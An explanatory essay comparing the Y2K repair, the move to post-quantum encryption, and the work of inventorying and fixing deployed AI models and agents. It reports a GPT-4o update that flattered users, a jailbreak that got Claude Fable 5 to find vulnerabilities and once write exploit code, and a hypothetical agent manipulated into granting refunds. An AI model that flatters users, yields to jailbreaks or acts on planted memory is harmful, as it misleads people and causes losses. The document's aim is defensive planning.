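# What the Year 2000 Repair and the Move to Post-Quantum Encryption Teach About Fixing Deployed AI

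## Background: the date bug, breakable encryption and unsafe AI behaviour

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in how computer systems recorded dates. The Y2K repair was the work governments and companies did in the 1990s to find and correct it. Organisations are now making a similarly broad change to encryption. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, so they are moving to post-quantum cryptography (PQC), a set of encryption and signature methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. AI companies also face a repair problem. They release models to very large numbers of people, learn afterwards that a model behaves harmfully in some circumstances, and then have to change or withdraw it when it is already in wide use.

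### Two digits for the year

For decades programmers stored the year as two digits, so that "97" meant 1997. They did it to save storage and cut operating costs, according to *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal departments by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Programmers in the 1970s knew that 2000 was coming, John D. Cook writes in his blog post *Quantum Y2K*, but they assumed that someone would have replaced their software by then.

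Suppose a customer opened a savings account in 1995 with $1,000 at 5 per cent simple interest. The bank's program finds the number of years by subtracting the two-digit opening year from the current one. In 1999 it computes 99 − 95 = 4 years and correctly arrives at $200 of interest. In 2000 the correct figures are 5 years and $250, but the program computes 00 − 95 = −95 years, and 1,000 × 0.05 × −95 gives −$4,750, so the customer appears to owe the bank money. If the program keeps the number of years in a field that has no place for a minus sign, the bank instead pays out 95 years of interest. In either case the program may not crash, because its arithmetic is correct, and it passes the wrong number on to the next program.

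Comparisons and sorting went wrong in the same way, since a program could read a card's expiry year of "01" as 1901. Programs that worked with future dates hit the fault before 2000. A program that read "00" as 1900 would also skip 29 February, because 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. GAO therefore counted a system as compliant only if it handled dates in both centuries and across the boundary between them, including leap years.

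GAO thought the fault could stop the tax service from processing returns, delay payments to disabled veterans, and mark unpaid student loans as paid. It told departments that the problem was "not technically challenging", but the repair was difficult because of the quantity and condition of the code. Many government systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, a single system could consist of hundreds of programs, and some of the affected software was stored in read-only memory chips. Each program handled dates in its own way, so someone had to check every one.

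### What a quantum computer would break

Two computers that share a secret key can encrypt everything they send each other. Public-key cryptography lets them agree on that key, a step called key establishment, even if they have never been in contact before and others may be listening. It uses a pair of keys, a public one that anybody may see and a private one that its owner keeps. It also provides digital signatures, which are cryptographic proof of who produced a message, a certificate or a piece of software. A web browser uses both key establishment and signatures whenever it opens a secure page, then switches to a faster shared-key method for the page itself.

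The private key is protected by calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main families, the public key contains a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number can derive the private key, as the opening problem of *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) explains. The other family uses elliptic curves. The owner adds an agreed point on a curve to itself a secret number of times. The resulting point is public, and an attacker has to work out the secret number. The best known attack on RSA with a 2,048-bit number, the usual size, takes an ordinary computer about 2<sup>112</sup> operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026).

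In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating cycle, and a small number shows how. Take 21. Start from 2 and keep doubling, writing down only the remainder after division by 21: 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then 2 again. The cycle has six steps. Half of six is three, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Now look at the neighbours of 8, which are 7 and 9. The largest factor that 7 has in common with 21 is 7, and for 9 it is 3. Those are the two primes. (Some starting numbers fail, in which case one picks another.)

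For a 2,048-bit number, the cycle is far too long to walk through step by step, but a quantum computer can find its length without doing so. It works out the remainders for a combination of very many exponents at once, then uses interference to cancel most of the useless outcomes, so that a measurement yields a value from which the cycle's length can be calculated. A similar method can recover the secret behind an elliptic-curve key. Shared-key encryption is much safer. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum attack on it, would still need about 2<sup>64</sup> steps one after another against the common AES-128 cipher, according to Żarski and colleagues. Organisations therefore have to replace only the public-key part.

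Nobody has a machine that can do this. Present quantum computers have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, their basic hardware units. These make so many errors that an attack would need a great many of them to build each reliable "logical" qubit. Żarski and colleagues list an earlier estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours, and a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney of under a million running for less than a week. For a common 256-bit elliptic curve, a team estimated in March 2026 that fewer than half a million would be enough to break it in minutes. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) gives the lowest qubit count of these for RSA-2048, 22,593 running for 3.14 days, but for a different kind of qubit.

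These estimates can't be compared directly, because each assumes a particular machine design. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the March paper, warns that one design able to break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits needs much more demanding wiring and nearly a month of running time, so a larger, simpler machine may be easier to build. Even so, the estimated requirements have fallen quickly. In NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, Andrew Regenscheid, a mathematician at the US standards agency, answers "We don't know" to the question of how close such a computer is. Cook doubts that quantum computing will become practical and says no quantum computer can yet factor even 21 without shortcuts that assume the answer, but he still thinks the world should prepare.

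One reason not to wait is that an attacker can begin before a quantum computer exists. Someone can record an encrypted connection today, including the key-establishment messages and the data that followed. The attacker cannot read the data now, but could later use a quantum computer to solve the key-establishment step, recover the secret key and decrypt it. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) said in December 2026 that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The threat matters for information that must stay secret for many years, such as health records or state secrets, because no later upgrade protects a copy that has already been taken. Forging signatures, by contrast, requires the quantum computer itself.

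NIST chose replacements through an open process in which cryptographers around the world attacked the candidates for seven years. It published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is for key establishment, in which one computer sends out a public key, another uses it to lock up a fresh secret, and only the holder of the private key can unlock it. ML-DSA is for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the attacker knows a position slightly off the grid and has to find the grid point it came from. The third standard, SLH-DSA, also makes signatures, but from hash functions. US federal agencies are working towards deadlines of 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures on their most important systems.

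"Quantum-resistant" means resistant to known attacks, and Żarski and colleagues note that this is not a proof of security. Cook recalls that cryptographers broke SIKE, a candidate that had advanced far in NIST's process, with about an hour's computing on a laptop. The designers of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, withdrew it in July 2026 after it had survived two rounds of evaluation. At the end of November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, though it saw no practical break. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. The day before, the NSA and two other US agencies had disclosed that AI companies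 had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. They gave no details and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". These events have strengthened the case for crypto-agility, the ability to replace a system's cryptographic method without rebuilding the system.

### Unsafe behaviour in deployed AI

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so there is usually no faulty line to find and correct. Sometimes an update introduces harmful behaviour. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In other cases a user deliberately elicits harmful behaviour with a jailbreak, a way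 of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, once, to produce code that exploited one.

Anthropic considered that jailbreak minor. Its tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it is most concerned about a "universal" jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic was judging its own product, however, and the US government took the report more seriously. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also concedes, against its own interest, that full resistance to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" for any model.

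How far a repair reaches depends on where the model runs, and there are four common arrangements. The simplest is hosting, in which the developer keeps the model's parameters on computers it controls and people use the model over the internet, as with ChatGPT or Claude.ai. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and releases it or offers access to it. It can change a hosted model for everyone without asking them to install anything.

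Often a second company stands between the developer and the user. A deployer is an organisation that builds an AI model into its own product or work. GitHub, for example, offers models from several developers inside its programming assistant, Copilot. The deployer typically adds its own instructions and filters and sends its customers' requests to the developer's service or to a cloud company that resells access. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The deployer's customers may not know which model they are using. Many deployers choose a fixed, dated version of a model, because an unannounced change could disrupt a product they have tested.

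An open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, is one whose parameters anyone can download, copy and run. People who have the file can alter it, including by training the safeguards out. If the developer releases a corrected version, it helps only those who choose to download it.

The remaining arrangement is the AI agent, a model connected to tools, credentials and often memory so that it can act as well as answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. This arrangement overlaps with the others because an agent may use a hosted or an open-weight model. An agent's actions can also have consequences outside the conversation, and correcting the model afterwards does not restore a deleted file or recall a sent message.

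### Kinds of fix

A safety fix is any change meant to stop a deployed AI system's harmful behaviour, from a new instruction to a replacement model. A patch is the narrowest kind, which targets a particular behaviour and leaves the version in service. Anthropic responded to the Amazon finding by patching its safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company reports that the new classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Some of this is deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block even requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them is still likely to reach only harmless material.

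Rollback means returning users to an earlier version, so it requires one that works and that people find acceptable. On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, three days after releasing it. Suspension means temporarily cutting off all access to a version. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, when it disabled Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every customer to comply with a US government directive.

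A recall is a formal duty to repair, replace or withdraw a product already in use, and to tell its users. The term comes from ordinary product safety, and a recall need not involve sending anything back. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its Autopilot driver-assistance system and delivered the remedy as a software update, a patch that legally counted as a recall. Retirement is the announced and permanent end of a version, whether or not it has a fault. In January 2025, Anthropic told customers that it would retire its Claude 2 model that July, which gave them six months to switch.

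### The three problems side by side

In *Q-Day (Y2Q) vs. Y2K*, Marin Ivezic compares the Year 2000 bug with Q-Day, the day a quantum computer can break current encryption. Ivezic founded a consultancy that advises on quantum security, so he has a commercial interest in making the threat seem urgent, but the differences he lists are hard to dispute. Y2K had a fixed date and no attacker, and everyone would see on 1 January 2000 whether the repairs had worked. The date of Q-Day is unknown, attackers may keep quiet about it when it comes, and no test today can certify that an organisation is safe. AI differs from both because its faults are already appearing and only some of them involve an attacker.

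| | Y2K | Public-key encryption | Unsafe AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fault the same everywhere? | Same cause, but different code in each program | Largely: a few algorithms appear in almost every product | No. It varies with the model, the version and the deployer's additions |
| Is the date known? | Yes, 1 January 2000, and earlier for programs that looked ahead | No, and attackers can copy data beforehand | No single date; failures already occur |
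| Does a finished replacement exist? | Yes, the four-digit year, though each system needed its own conversion | Yes, since August 2024, with some doubt about the long run | No. Developers can block particular behaviours or return to an older version |
| Is there an adversary? | No | Yes | Sometimes: jailbreaks have one, the GPT-4o update had none |
| Can success be tested? | Largely, by running systems with later dates | Partly. Engineers can check that the new method works, but cannot rule out a future attack | Partly. Developers can test for known failures, but cannot rule out others |

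## Finding every affected system

An organisation cannot repair a system it does not know it has. All three repairs therefore depend on an inventory, a maintained list of the affected systems with the owner, version and dependencies of each. Making one can take a long time. It held up the US aviation agency for months in 1997, and federal agencies are still working on their encryption inventories more than three years after they began.

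### The audit office's five phases

GAO divided the Y2K repair into five phases in 1997, and agencies across the government used them to plan the work and report on it. In the awareness phase, managers defined the problem, won the backing of top executives and appointed someone to run the programme. In assessment, staff listed the agency's systems, judged what would happen if each one failed and decided how to handle each one. During renovation, programmers converted, replaced or eliminated systems. They tested the results during validation and put them into service during implementation.

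If staff missed a system during assessment, nobody would repair or test it later. GAO wanted agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998, so they would have about eighteen months for testing and installation. By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 major departments and agencies had completed their assessments. The other twelve accounted for about 70 per cent of the expected federal cost.

GAO told agencies to identify their core business areas first, then list the systems behind each one. For every system, staff recorded its hardware, programming language, database software, operating system, telecommunications links and owner, the other systems it exchanged data with, and whether its source code and documentation still existed. If an agency had lost a program's source code, the text that programmers write and edit, it had to replace the program because it could not be repaired. The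 list of data exchanges mattered because a repaired program might start sending four-digit years to a system that expected two digits.

Some of the affected equipment did not belong to the computer department. GAO gave telephone switches and the systems that run buildings as examples, and asked agencies to search for them separately.

The agency then ranked the systems it had found. It had to convert or replace mission-critical systems, which its core work could not do without. It should also convert or replace systems that supported important functions, but those that supported marginal ones could wait. GAO insisted on this ranking because it considered Y2K mainly a business problem, and a manager could not tell from a bare list of programs which failure would stop benefit payments.

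Totals of affected systems from different agencies are hard to compare because agencies could count the same equipment differently. DVIDS's *Y2K Problem Will Be Nuisance, Not Crisis* reports that John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, said his department had 14 mission-critical intelligence systems with 300 separate projects behind them. One agency could have counted 14 items where another counted 300.

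According to the chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the national effort, no federal agency had a complete IT inventory before the Y2K problem. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of what agencies had learned, reports his remark. This is the judgement of one official who had led the repair effort, but audits of individual agencies point the same way. Several agencies kept using their inventories afterwards. The Environmental Protection Agency could see its hardware, software and licences by department for the first time, and the housing department had a record of how its systems depended on one another and on outside partners.

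### How the aviation agency lost time and recovered it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control. In the 1990s, each of its 20 centres for high-altitude traffic relied on about 50 interrelated computer systems. Most of the agency's systems existed nowhere else, so it could not simply wait for vendors to send corrected versions.

One fault shows why the FAA needed to check every system. When the main computer in those centres started up, it worked out the day of the week from the date and used it to choose that day's scheduled flight plans. 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, but 1 January 1900 was a Monday, so an uncorrected machine could have loaded Monday's flights. FAA officials believed they had fixed this fault, but they conceded that others might exist because they had not finished looking.

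The agency set itself a deadline of 31 May 1997 for the inventory, but it did not appoint a programme manager until July and missed the deadline. On 15 November its list had 619 systems, made up of about 18,000 subsystems and 65 million lines of code. On 29 December it had 741, so the November plans had left out more than a hundred systems. The number of mission-critical systems rose from 329 to 420 in the same six weeks.

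GAO concluded in *FAA Computer Systems* (January 1998) that the FAA would not be ready in time at its current pace. The agency had decided what to do with only 84 of the 329 systems it had called mission-critical in November. Of those, 34 already handled the date correctly, 32 needed repair, 8 needed replacement, 2 were due for retirement and 8 were awaiting certification. The FAA estimated that the whole programme would cost $246 million, but GAO considered that figure unreliable because the agency did not yet know how many systems needed repair. The programme manager, who retired at the end of December, had no authority to enforce a common policy, so each of the FAA's 13 divisions could decide whether and when to act.

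The FAA then set up a strong central office, which issued mandatory standards for every division and kept a database of repair schedules and milestones. Between May and August 1998 the share of air traffic control components that the agency had repaired rose from 11 to 59 per cent, according to Route Fifty's *Readying for 2000* (1998). In March 1999 the FAA still had to put 141 mission-critical systems into service (GAO, 1999), which meant roughly 4,500 installations, each of one system at one site. On 30 June it reported that all 424 mission-critical systems and 204 others were ready. The mission-critical count had hardly changed since December 1997, which suggests that the list was nearly complete by then.

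GAO checked the report by picking 18 systems at eight facilities, 49 installations in all, and looking for evidence that technicians had made the changes. Willemssen (1999) reported in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, his testimony to Congress for GAO, that 39 of the installations needed an entry in the maintenance records and that all 39 had one. Of the other ten, five were leased systems that a contractor ran, two were prototypes that NASA maintained, and three were not in operation at the sites. The FAA's maintenance records did not cover the leased equipment or the prototypes, so a list drawn only from those records would have missed equipment inside the agency's own buildings.

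The list also began to go out of date immediately. From May 1999 the agency required owners to report any change to a certified system, because a change could bring the date fault back. By 24 August its Y2K office had received three such reports. When the auditors searched the national maintenance database for the period since 1 July, they counted 967 completed modifications that should have been linked to reports. FAA officials replied that many of these predated July and that technicians had failed to say so. One report could also cover the same change at several sites, so fewer than 967 reports were missing, but the agency could not say how many. The policy had no filing deadline until the FAA added one the day before the hearing.

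### Thin lines

The Defense Department had a much longer list, with 2,107 mission-critical systems and 4,749 others. It could check each system separately, but an order to an aircraft might pass through a dozen of them, and certifying each one did not prove that the order would arrive. The department therefore asked each military command which systems it needed to carry out its missions. It called the smallest set that could do a given job a "thin line".

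Commanders started from their critical missions, broke these into tasks, and traced each task through the systems it used. The central list of these "thin-line" systems had 452 entries, about a fifth of the mission-critical total. Planners set aside the systems they already trusted and those that did not process dates, which left 358 for the joint exercises. The individual services remained responsible for the rest. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, commands that did this analysis found on average that only a third of their systems were critical. Before Y2K, it adds, nobody in the department had worked out these thin lines.

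*Using the Lessons of Y2K to Improve Information Systems Architecture* (Brown, Fisher and colleagues, 2000) describes how the joint US and South Korean command looked for affected systems. Its planners began with the standard lists of tasks the command had to be able to perform, which contained far too many to examine. They dropped tasks that other organisations had already evaluated on identical systems, asked staff from every branch to cut the remainder, and ended with 15, including missile defence and the choice of targets. Those 15 tasks depended on 33 information systems.

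The planners next needed to know how the machines were connected. With so many organisations involved, no single person knew the full configuration behind every task. In many cases the team "walked" the line, following a message from sender to recipient through every server, network and workstation, and drew a diagram of the route. The diagrams showed where each component was and where testers could collect a copy of the message for comparison.

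This method finds dependencies that a list of assets can miss, because it follows each task through the systems it uses. But it finds only what the chosen tasks use, so a system outside the 15 tasks could still fail. The Pentagon accepted that gap because the services were checking the remaining systems one by one. The exercises also turned up a familiar problem with records. People had installed different versions of programs on their own computers, and as a result some offices could no longer communicate with each other.

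### Why encryption is harder to find

A programmer looking for date faults could search for clues such as a field with a date in its name or a year on a printed form. Encryption is harder to spot, since a web page looks the same whichever method protects it. NIST lists protocols, applications, software, hardware, firmware and infrastructure as places where an organisation may have to change an algorithm. In a single office, the firewall, the staff door cards and the chip that proves a laptop's identity may all rely on public-key methods. The organisation bought most of these products and has never seen their code.

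A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program. A web application's list might include OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with its version number. The owner can use the list to find where there is encryption but can learn little from it about which kind, because OpenSSL supports many algorithms and an administrator can choose among them in a configuration file. A cryptographic bill of materials records which algorithms a system uses, where it uses them and for what.

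The inventory entry for a payroll website, for example, might list elliptic-curve key establishment for visitors' connections, a certificate with a 2,048-bit RSA key, AES-256 for the pages, and nightly backups whose encryption key is protected by RSA. The owner can plan the work from these four items. The connections need ML-KEM, and the backups need new protection early because an attacker may already have copied them. The certificate needs a new signature method, which depends on the company that issues it. AES-256 can stay. A software bill of materials that listed only "OpenSSL" would not have been enough for any of these decisions.

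In June 2026 President Trump ordered NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to write guidance on cryptographic bills of materials. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) expects difficulties, because organisations that adopted software bills of materials have struggled to agree on standards, keep the lists up to date and fit them into existing work. Organisations face the same questions with the cryptographic version about who owns the record and who corrects it.

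The government's budget office (OMB), which oversees the federal migration, considers manual searching often insufficient. Its *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) recommends three kinds of automated tool that feed one central record. Each kind misses some uses of encryption. Network scanners detect the protocols and algorithms that computers use on their connections, but they miss files encrypted on a disk and chips that check a signature at start-up. A scanner that only listens to traffic also cannot read the certificate in a connection that uses TLS 1.3, the current web security protocol, because the protocol encrypts it. To read it, the scanner has to connect to the server itself. Code analysis finds calls to encryption functions, but only in programs the agency can examine, which excludes much of the software it buys. Tools that read software bills of materials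 depend on suppliers to write good ones.

OMB advises agencies to treat any public-key algorithm as vulnerable, including one the scanners do not recognise, unless someone has definitively shown that it resists quantum attack.

### What the federal encryption inventories have delivered

A December 2022 law requires federal agencies to keep a current inventory of the systems that a quantum computer could break, according to PolicyRisk's *Inventory of cryptographic systems; migration to post-quantum cryptography*. Agencies repeat the inventory every year until 2035. After the first round, in 2023, Nick Polk, an adviser to the government's chief information security officer, said that the civilian government had a comprehensive inventory of public-key cryptography across its critical systems for the first time. But the results were mixed, and Polk admitted that "We didn't get it perfect the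 first time", according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies take ‘most important’ first step with inventorying cryptography*.

By June 2026, OMB could say that the inventories had helped agencies identify old systems that would be too difficult or costly to convert, and it told agencies to prioritize replacing or shutting down systems that cannot support the new methods. But OMB also made inventory a main task for 2026 and 2027, which would not have been necessary if the 2023 lists had been complete. It gave agencies until 22 October 2026 to submit migration plans that named the methods and tools they were using to find their cryptography.

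Officials also disagree about how much a list is worth by itself. Marisol Cruz Cain, who directs GAO's work on cybersecurity, told Congress that without a complete risk assessment agencies were "not even prepared to start" protecting their systems and moving them to PQC, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO wants ONCD to be the central office for the nation's strategy* reports. Polk called the same lists a baseline for planning. They can both be right, because an agency may know that a server uses RSA without knowing which services would stop if the server did. GAO had asked for the second kind of information in its Y2K guide.

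Stephen Hunt of HCLSoftware told FedTech (2026) that agencies tend to treat inventories as compliance projects and shelve them once the audit closes. He said the data "may be accurate the day it's delivered" but is out of date a week later. HCLSoftware sells to federal agencies, but the FAA's 967 modifications make his complaint easy to believe. Otto reports that in December 2026 the NSA again told operators of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms and decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch.

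### What organisations know about their AI

A developer that hosts its own model can see which customer accounts are using which version, because every request passes through its computers. Neither of the older repairs offered this advantage. In 1997, for example, nobody could get a list of every program with two-digit years from a central computer.

The developer can see only its own customers, though. If a cloud company resells the model, the developer may not know who buys it. A shop that buys a chat service from a software firm may not hear when the firm changes the model behind it. With an open-weight model, the developer has no usage records for copies that other people run. Each party can list its own direct suppliers and customers, but somebody has to combine the lists before a warning from the developer can reach the shop.

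Governments were the first large organisations to publish lists of their AI, but they did not compile them to find systems that need fixing. A US federal AI use-case inventory records what an agency uses AI for, chiefly so that the public and overseers can see it. In December 2023 GAO recommended that fifteen agencies update their inventories to include required information and bring the data into line with official guidance. That finding predates the wide use of agents, so it is evidence of a poor start but cannot show how complete the lists are now. Even a complete list of uses would be a weak basis for a safety fix. An entry might record that an agency uses AI to summarise letters from the public, but an engineer responding to a fault in one model version needs to know which version reads the letters.

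An AI bill of materials is meant to supply that detail. It extends the software list to models, their versions, the data used to train or adjust them, and related components. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, both have fields for this. The encryption experience suggests caution, because someone still has to fill in those fields. A developer may also decline to disclose its training data, just as vendors in the 1990s guarded their source code.

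Agents need an additional record, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with access to a bank account. An agent registry lists each agent's identifier, its permissions and the person responsible for it. Voluntary registration would probably miss many agents. A stricter approach is to issue credentials, the keys and passwords that let software into other systems, only to registered agents, so that an unregistered agent can't get into the payments system.

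That control fails when an agent uses a person's access. Claude Code, for example, can use whatever the employee running it can use, so its actions may look like the employee's own to other systems. Staff can also paste company documents into a chatbot through a personal account, which creates no purchase record or company credential. This unapproved use resembles the leased equipment missing from the FAA's maintenance records and the programs that military staff installed on their own machines. A survey can estimate how common it is but can't identify which computers to fix. To do that, an organisation would have to combine network logs, expense claims and records of software permissions, and each of these would still miss an employee who uses a private phone.

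### One agent, entry by entry

Suppose a furniture retailer has an agent that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds of up to £100. The retailer bought the chat software from a small firm, which accesses the model through a cloud company. A useful inventory entry for this agent would look something like this.

| Item | What the retailer records | When a fix needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | The customer-service manager; order questions and small refunds | Always, since someone has to approve the change and deal with customers |
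| Model and version | The exact dated version, and the day the agent started using it | Rollback, retirement, and finding past conversations that the fault affected |
| Suppliers | The developer, the cloud company and the chat-software firm, with a contact at each | Any fix made outside the retailer |
| Instructions | The current text and earlier texts, with dates | A new instruction, or a return to an older model |
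| Classifier | The developer's classifier, the retailer's own filter, and the model that takes over when either blocks a request | A classifier patch |
| Tools | Look up an order, change an address, issue a refund | Limiting what the agent can do |
| Credentials | The keys for the order database and the payments system, and who can cancel each | Stopping harmful actions quickly |
| Memory | Notes on returning customers, where they are stored and for how long | Cleaning up after someone has manipulated the agent |

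To check the entry, the retailer could use the thin-line method to trace one refund. A customer types a complaint. The chat software adds the retailer's instructions and the retailer's notes on that customer, then sends everything to the cloud company. A classifier screens this input, the model generates a refund request, and the chat software uses a credential to pass that request to the payments system. If the team finds a component along the way that is missing from the entry, such as a translation service that the chat firm added last month, the entry is incomplete.

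Suppose the developer announces that one version of its model gives in too easily when people insist. The retailer needs to know exactly which version it used to tell whether the warning applies. A product name would not be enough, because in April 2025 "GPT-4o" referred to the model both before and after the update that made it flatter users. The retailer also needs the start date to know which past refunds to review. Before it returns to an older version, it needs the instructions used with that version, because staff may have rewritten them to suit the newer model.

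A classifier patch requires different entries. If the developer installs the patch on its own service, the retailer has to find out whether it also covers requests sent through the cloud company. The retailer also needs to know what happens to blocked requests. If they go to an older model, as they do with Fable 5, some customers will be talking to a model the retailer has never listed or tested with its refund tool.

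Sometimes changing the model would not help much. If a customer has persuaded the agent to save a note that his account qualifies for automatic refunds, a new model will read the same note and may act on it. Staff have to use the entry for memory to find the note and delete it. Until they do, the quickest protection is to cancel the credential for the payments system, which stops the agent from paying anyone but lets it keep answering questions about delivery dates. If the entry lists only the model, the retailer's only quick option is to switch the whole service off.

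A suspension leaves the least time to find affected systems. The FAA spent months compiling its list in 1997, but a deployer could not have done that after Anthropic cut off Fable 5. The deployer would have needed to know already which services used the model, and which other model or group of employees could take over.

An inventory entry proves less about an AI system than it did in the older repairs. Once FAA engineers had listed a system, they could examine its code and determine whether it mishandled dates. An encryption inventory is almost enough by itself to identify vulnerable systems, because any system that uses RSA for signatures is vulnerable. The retailer's entry shows only that the agent uses a version in which someone has found a fault. Whether this agent would give away refunds depends on its instructions, its tools and what customers say to it, so the retailer still has to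 test it.

Inventory entries for AI systems also go out of date faster. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, so an annual inventory like the federal one would probably have missed it. For models and agents, the software that changes a version, tool or credential has to write the new entry as it makes the change.

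## Choosing what to fix first and setting deadlines

Once an organisation has an inventory, it has to decide which systems to repair first and how quickly. For Y2K, the final deadline was fixed, so managers only had to set interim ones. Nobody knows when a quantum computer will break today's encryption, so governments and companies have had to set the final deadline themselves. A developer that discovers harmful behaviour in a deployed AI model usually has hours or weeks to act and must judge the urgency by the damage the behaviour could do.

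### Counting back from 1 January 2000

The federal government was slow to start on Y2K, and Congress pushed it. A House subcommittee held the first hearing on the problem in April 1996 and soon began publishing report cards on each agency's progress. OMB then ordered the major departments to report every quarter, starting on 15 May 1997. From the first reports, it calculated that only 21 per cent of the mission-critical systems in the 24 largest departments and agencies could handle the new century.

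OMB used the reports to decide which agencies to press. Later in 1997 it sorted the agencies into three tiers, according to GAO. Four had not shown enough evidence of progress, twelve had made some progress but still worried OMB, and eight seemed to be moving fast enough. In 1998 OMB told the sixteen agencies in the two weaker tiers to report every month, and the Vice President met the leaders of the agencies OMB considered furthest behind.

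Early in 1998 OMB also made the interim deadlines earlier. Agencies now had to finish renovating their code by September 1998 instead of December, and to have the repaired systems in service by March 1999 instead of November. Under the old schedule, an agency could have installed its last system a month or two before 2000, leaving little time to correct a bad repair. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the March deadline, but OMB then knew which 11 had missed it, and those agencies still had nine months to finish.

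In the same month OMB shifted its focus to programmes, naming a lead agency for each of 42 high-impact ones, such as food stamps and Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older Americans. States administered ten of these programmes, so a federal department could have repaired all its own computers and still been unable to deliver the benefits.

Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) reported that 99.9 per cent of mission-critical systems were ready by mid-December 1999. The agencies reported that figure themselves, although auditors and contractors reviewed some of the work, and it left out every system that an agency had not called mission-critical. Agencies also changed their lists of critical systems over time. The FAA alone added about 90 systems in six weeks of 1997, so the 21 per cent and the 99.9 per cent cover different sets of systems. Even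 so, the rise is far too large for changes in the lists to explain.

The subcommittee gave the government a B+ on its final report card. Letter grades are crude measures, but the Department of Energy told GAO that such visible scores got senior managers' attention and motivated staff. Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings on Y2K within four years, so an agency head with a poor grade could expect to explain it in public.

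### What Social Security gained by starting in 1989

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, recognised the Year 2000 problem in 1989, eight years before OMB asked for quarterly reports. The agency ran more than 300 mission-critical systems on over 35 million lines of code that its own staff had written, plus hundreds of commercial products.

The early start gave SSA time to check its work twice. Changes made to an application after it had been repaired and certified could introduce new date errors, so the agency ran a tool over its certified applications to find them. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000) reports that by July 1999 the tool had covered about 92 per cent of the 284 applications it could read and had found more than 1,500 date errors. At that point SSA had corrected, recertified and returned to service only about 44 applications.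 It finished the rest by December. An agency that had installed its first repairs that autumn would hardly have had time for this second check.

SSA started its Year 2000 repairs early but still overlooked some risks. In 1997, eight years after SSA began the work, GAO found that it faced serious risks from the systems of the 54 state offices that help decide disability claims, from its data exchanges with outside organisations, and from its lack of plans for a failure. SSA had made the most progress on the mainframe systems it controlled itself.

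When the date changed, SSA identified three faults, all minor. Some emails carried the date 1900, others showed the wrong century in the subject line, and some office reports dropped a zero from the year. GAO partly credited SSA's early start for this result. The benefit of starting early is less clear when SSA is compared with other agencies, because the FAA started late and also kept flights running. But the FAA came closer to disruption. A system that warns of dangerous wind changes near the ground failed at eight sites, and restoring them all took about two hours. GAO noted that the failure could have affected flights if the weather had been severe.

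In its comments on GAO's review, OMB later warned against drawing too much from the Y2K success. It argued that Y2K had been a finite problem with a fixed deadline, and therefore much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. GAO agreed that Y2K was unusual but thought that central leadership and regular reporting would help elsewhere too. The move to post-quantum encryption is a good test of that disagreement because its deadline is unknown.

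### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple rule for deciding whether an organisation has left it too late. Let X be the number of years its data must stay secret, Y the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and Z the number of years until someone can break the old method. The organisation has a problem if

X + Y > Z.

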